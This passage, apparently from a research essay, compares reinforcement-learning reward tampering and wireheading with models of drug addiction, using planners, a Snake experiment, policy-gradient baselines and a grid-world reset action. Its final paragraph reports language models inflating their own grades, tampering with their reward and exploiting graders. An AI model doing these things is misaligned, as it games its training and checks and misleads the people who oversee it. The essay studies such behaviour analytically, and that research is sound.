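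The planner that uses its present reward function won't choose to start taking the drug, but an accidental dose can still addict it. After one dose, its reward function values the drug at 2, and it takes the drug from then on. Suppose it can gain 0.5 by taking a shortcut with a 10% chance of an accidental dose, and ten trials remain. A planner that ignores how a dose would change its behaviour takes the shortcut, while one that foresees the change expects to lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 and avoids the shortcut.

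Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, apply Redish's ideas to an artificial agent, but without his floor on the drug's prediction error. Their agent plays the computer game Snake, in which eating seeds earns reward and makes the snake longer and harder to steer. They add a drug that gives k times the reward of a seed but adds more than k times the length, so the snake fills the board after earning less total reward. They define addiction as pursuing short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. The drug's reward counts towards the snake's score, so taking it is closer to impatience and is not reward tampering.

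The experiments are weak evidence even for that. The paper derives a condition that guarantees addiction, which for its 8-by-8 board requires k to be above 55. The strongest drug had a k of 6, but the paper says it met the condition. Agents with access to a rewarding drug scored lower than those whose drug did nothing, but they ate only slightly more drug than seeds, and the difference was not significant. Their snakes also grew by four or eight squares with each dose, which alone could explain the lower scores.

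### Learning without a stored value

Developers often train language models with policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. After each action, the method subtracts a baseline, an estimate of the usual reward, from the reward received. The difference is called the advantage, and the action becomes more likely if it is positive. When an agent chooses between a drug and a task, its probability of choosing the drug grows, on average, whenever the drug's advantage is higher than the task's.

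Inflated reward has the same effect here as in TD learning. If a dose registers as a reward of 2 and the task as 1, the drug has the higher advantage whatever the baseline, so the agent learns to choose the drug over the task.

The effect of a floor on the advantage depends on the baseline. Suppose the task gives a reward of 1, the drug gives 0, and the baseline is the average reward the agent has received. If the agent chooses the drug 10% of the time, the baseline is 0.9 and the task's advantage is 0.1. The floor sets the drug's advantage at only 0.025, so drug use falls. It settles at 2.5%, where the two advantages are equal.

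The result is different if the floor also affects how the agent learns its baseline. Each dose then raises the baseline, which settles just above 1. The task's reward is now slightly below the baseline, while the drug still produces an error of 0.025, so the drug's share of choices grows until it takes over. With a floor this small, the takeover in Redish's model therefore requires a learned value that incorporates the false error. Some language-model training uses the average reward of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline, and a small floor would not cause a takeover in that case. A floor as large as the task's reward would cause one with either baseline.

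Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, tested a policy-gradient method with a homeostatic reward. The agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It also earned reward for reducing three needs: exploring, grasping and opening. In some runs, it could reset all three needs to zero with a single action. Metoyer classifies this as input tampering because the action changes the needs, which are inputs to the reward function.

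The total relief in an episode cannot exceed the starting drive, here 0.75, by the same identity that Keramati and Gutkin used. Reaching the goal gave more reward than that on every layout Metoyer checked, so under the best policy the agent resets its needs once or twice and still completes the task. But only 2 of 80 agents with the reset action learned to solve the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 agents succeeded with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it.

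These agents do not look much like addicts. Their choices stayed close to random, and in some settings they pressed the reset less often than chance. Their needs were nearly always low, which apparently left them little to learn from. They did respond to a penalty for pressing the reset. In one setting, only 3 of 20 agents solved the task when the penalty was 0.01 per press, but all 20 solved it when the penalty was 0.1.

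Another behaviour in the same study looks more like addiction and involves no tampering. When needs grew quickly, many agents without the reset action repeatedly picked up and dropped the key. This kept the need for grasping low, but the other two needs stayed near their maximum and total relief was well below zero. At one growth rate, 18 of 20 agents did this. The behaviour disappeared when Metoyer turned off a step that rescales the advantages, and it did not last in the second task, so it depends on details of the training method as well as on the reward.

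### Stumbling on a drug and seeking one

A planner can decide to tamper before it has ever done so, as in the four-agent example. People also plan to try drugs, but usually because they expect pleasure or company, not because they want to change what they value. In most addiction models, the strong motivation to take a drug results from using it.

An agent that tampers successfully gets more of the reward it maximizes, whereas drug users in two accounts of addiction do poorly even by the standard of their own rewards. In Redish's model, the drug's value rises far above the reward it delivers, and in incentive-sensitization theory, a person can want a drug that she hardly likes.

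Another difference, Ring and Orseau note, is that their reward-maximizing agent can use the delusion box and still reason and receive information about the world. They think the planners that pursue a goal or predict their observations are more like human drug users, because these planners must blind themselves to the world. They also consider a world that can damage the agent's code. Under simple assumptions, the reward maximizer then behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive, since damage would end its supply of reward. The rats with electrodes, by contrast, forgot to eat and sleep, according to Everitt and colleagues (2019).

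All this assumes that the agent pursues reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* questions that assumption. In training, reward strengthens whatever led to it, but the trained agent need not represent reward or have it as a goal. For example, if the inflated-reward learner never tries the drug, the value it assigns to the drug stays at 0, and it keeps doing the task however much reward the drug would have brought.

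Human behaviour gives some support to the argument that reward-trained agents need not tamper with their reward. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* treats human intelligence as the product of model-based reinforcement learning within a lifetime, with reward functions that evolution supplied. If that is right, people who understand what heroin does and refuse it are reward-trained agents that choose not to tamper.

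One reply is that Turner's argument does not protect against planners designed to explicitly maximize predicted reward. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, calls wireheading almost by definition the most rational choice for them. Another reply is that training could produce reward-seeking agents even if nobody designed them that way. An agent that aims at reward may score as well during training as one that aims at the task, or better if the task can be gamed, so training could produce either. Everitt and colleagues (2019) add that people can see how such exploits lead to reward, and that a future system could see it too. This shows only that a system could find the exploit, since whether it would use it depends on what training has made it value.

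Recent experiments show that trained language models sometimes tamper with their reward. Metoyer reports that Africa and Ting found that models inflated their own grades when those grades set their reward. Metoyer also cites Denison and colleagues, who found that models trained in environments they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward, and Çağatan and Zhao, whose language-model agents settled into exploits before they discovered safer strategies. These results count against the idea that reward-trained systems will leave their reward process alone. They do not show that the models pursue reward as a goal, because a model could have learned a habit of exploiting graders. Researchers could use a form of outcome devaluation to find out, by telling a trained model that its grade no longer affects its reward and checking, before any further training, whether it still inflates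 the grade.
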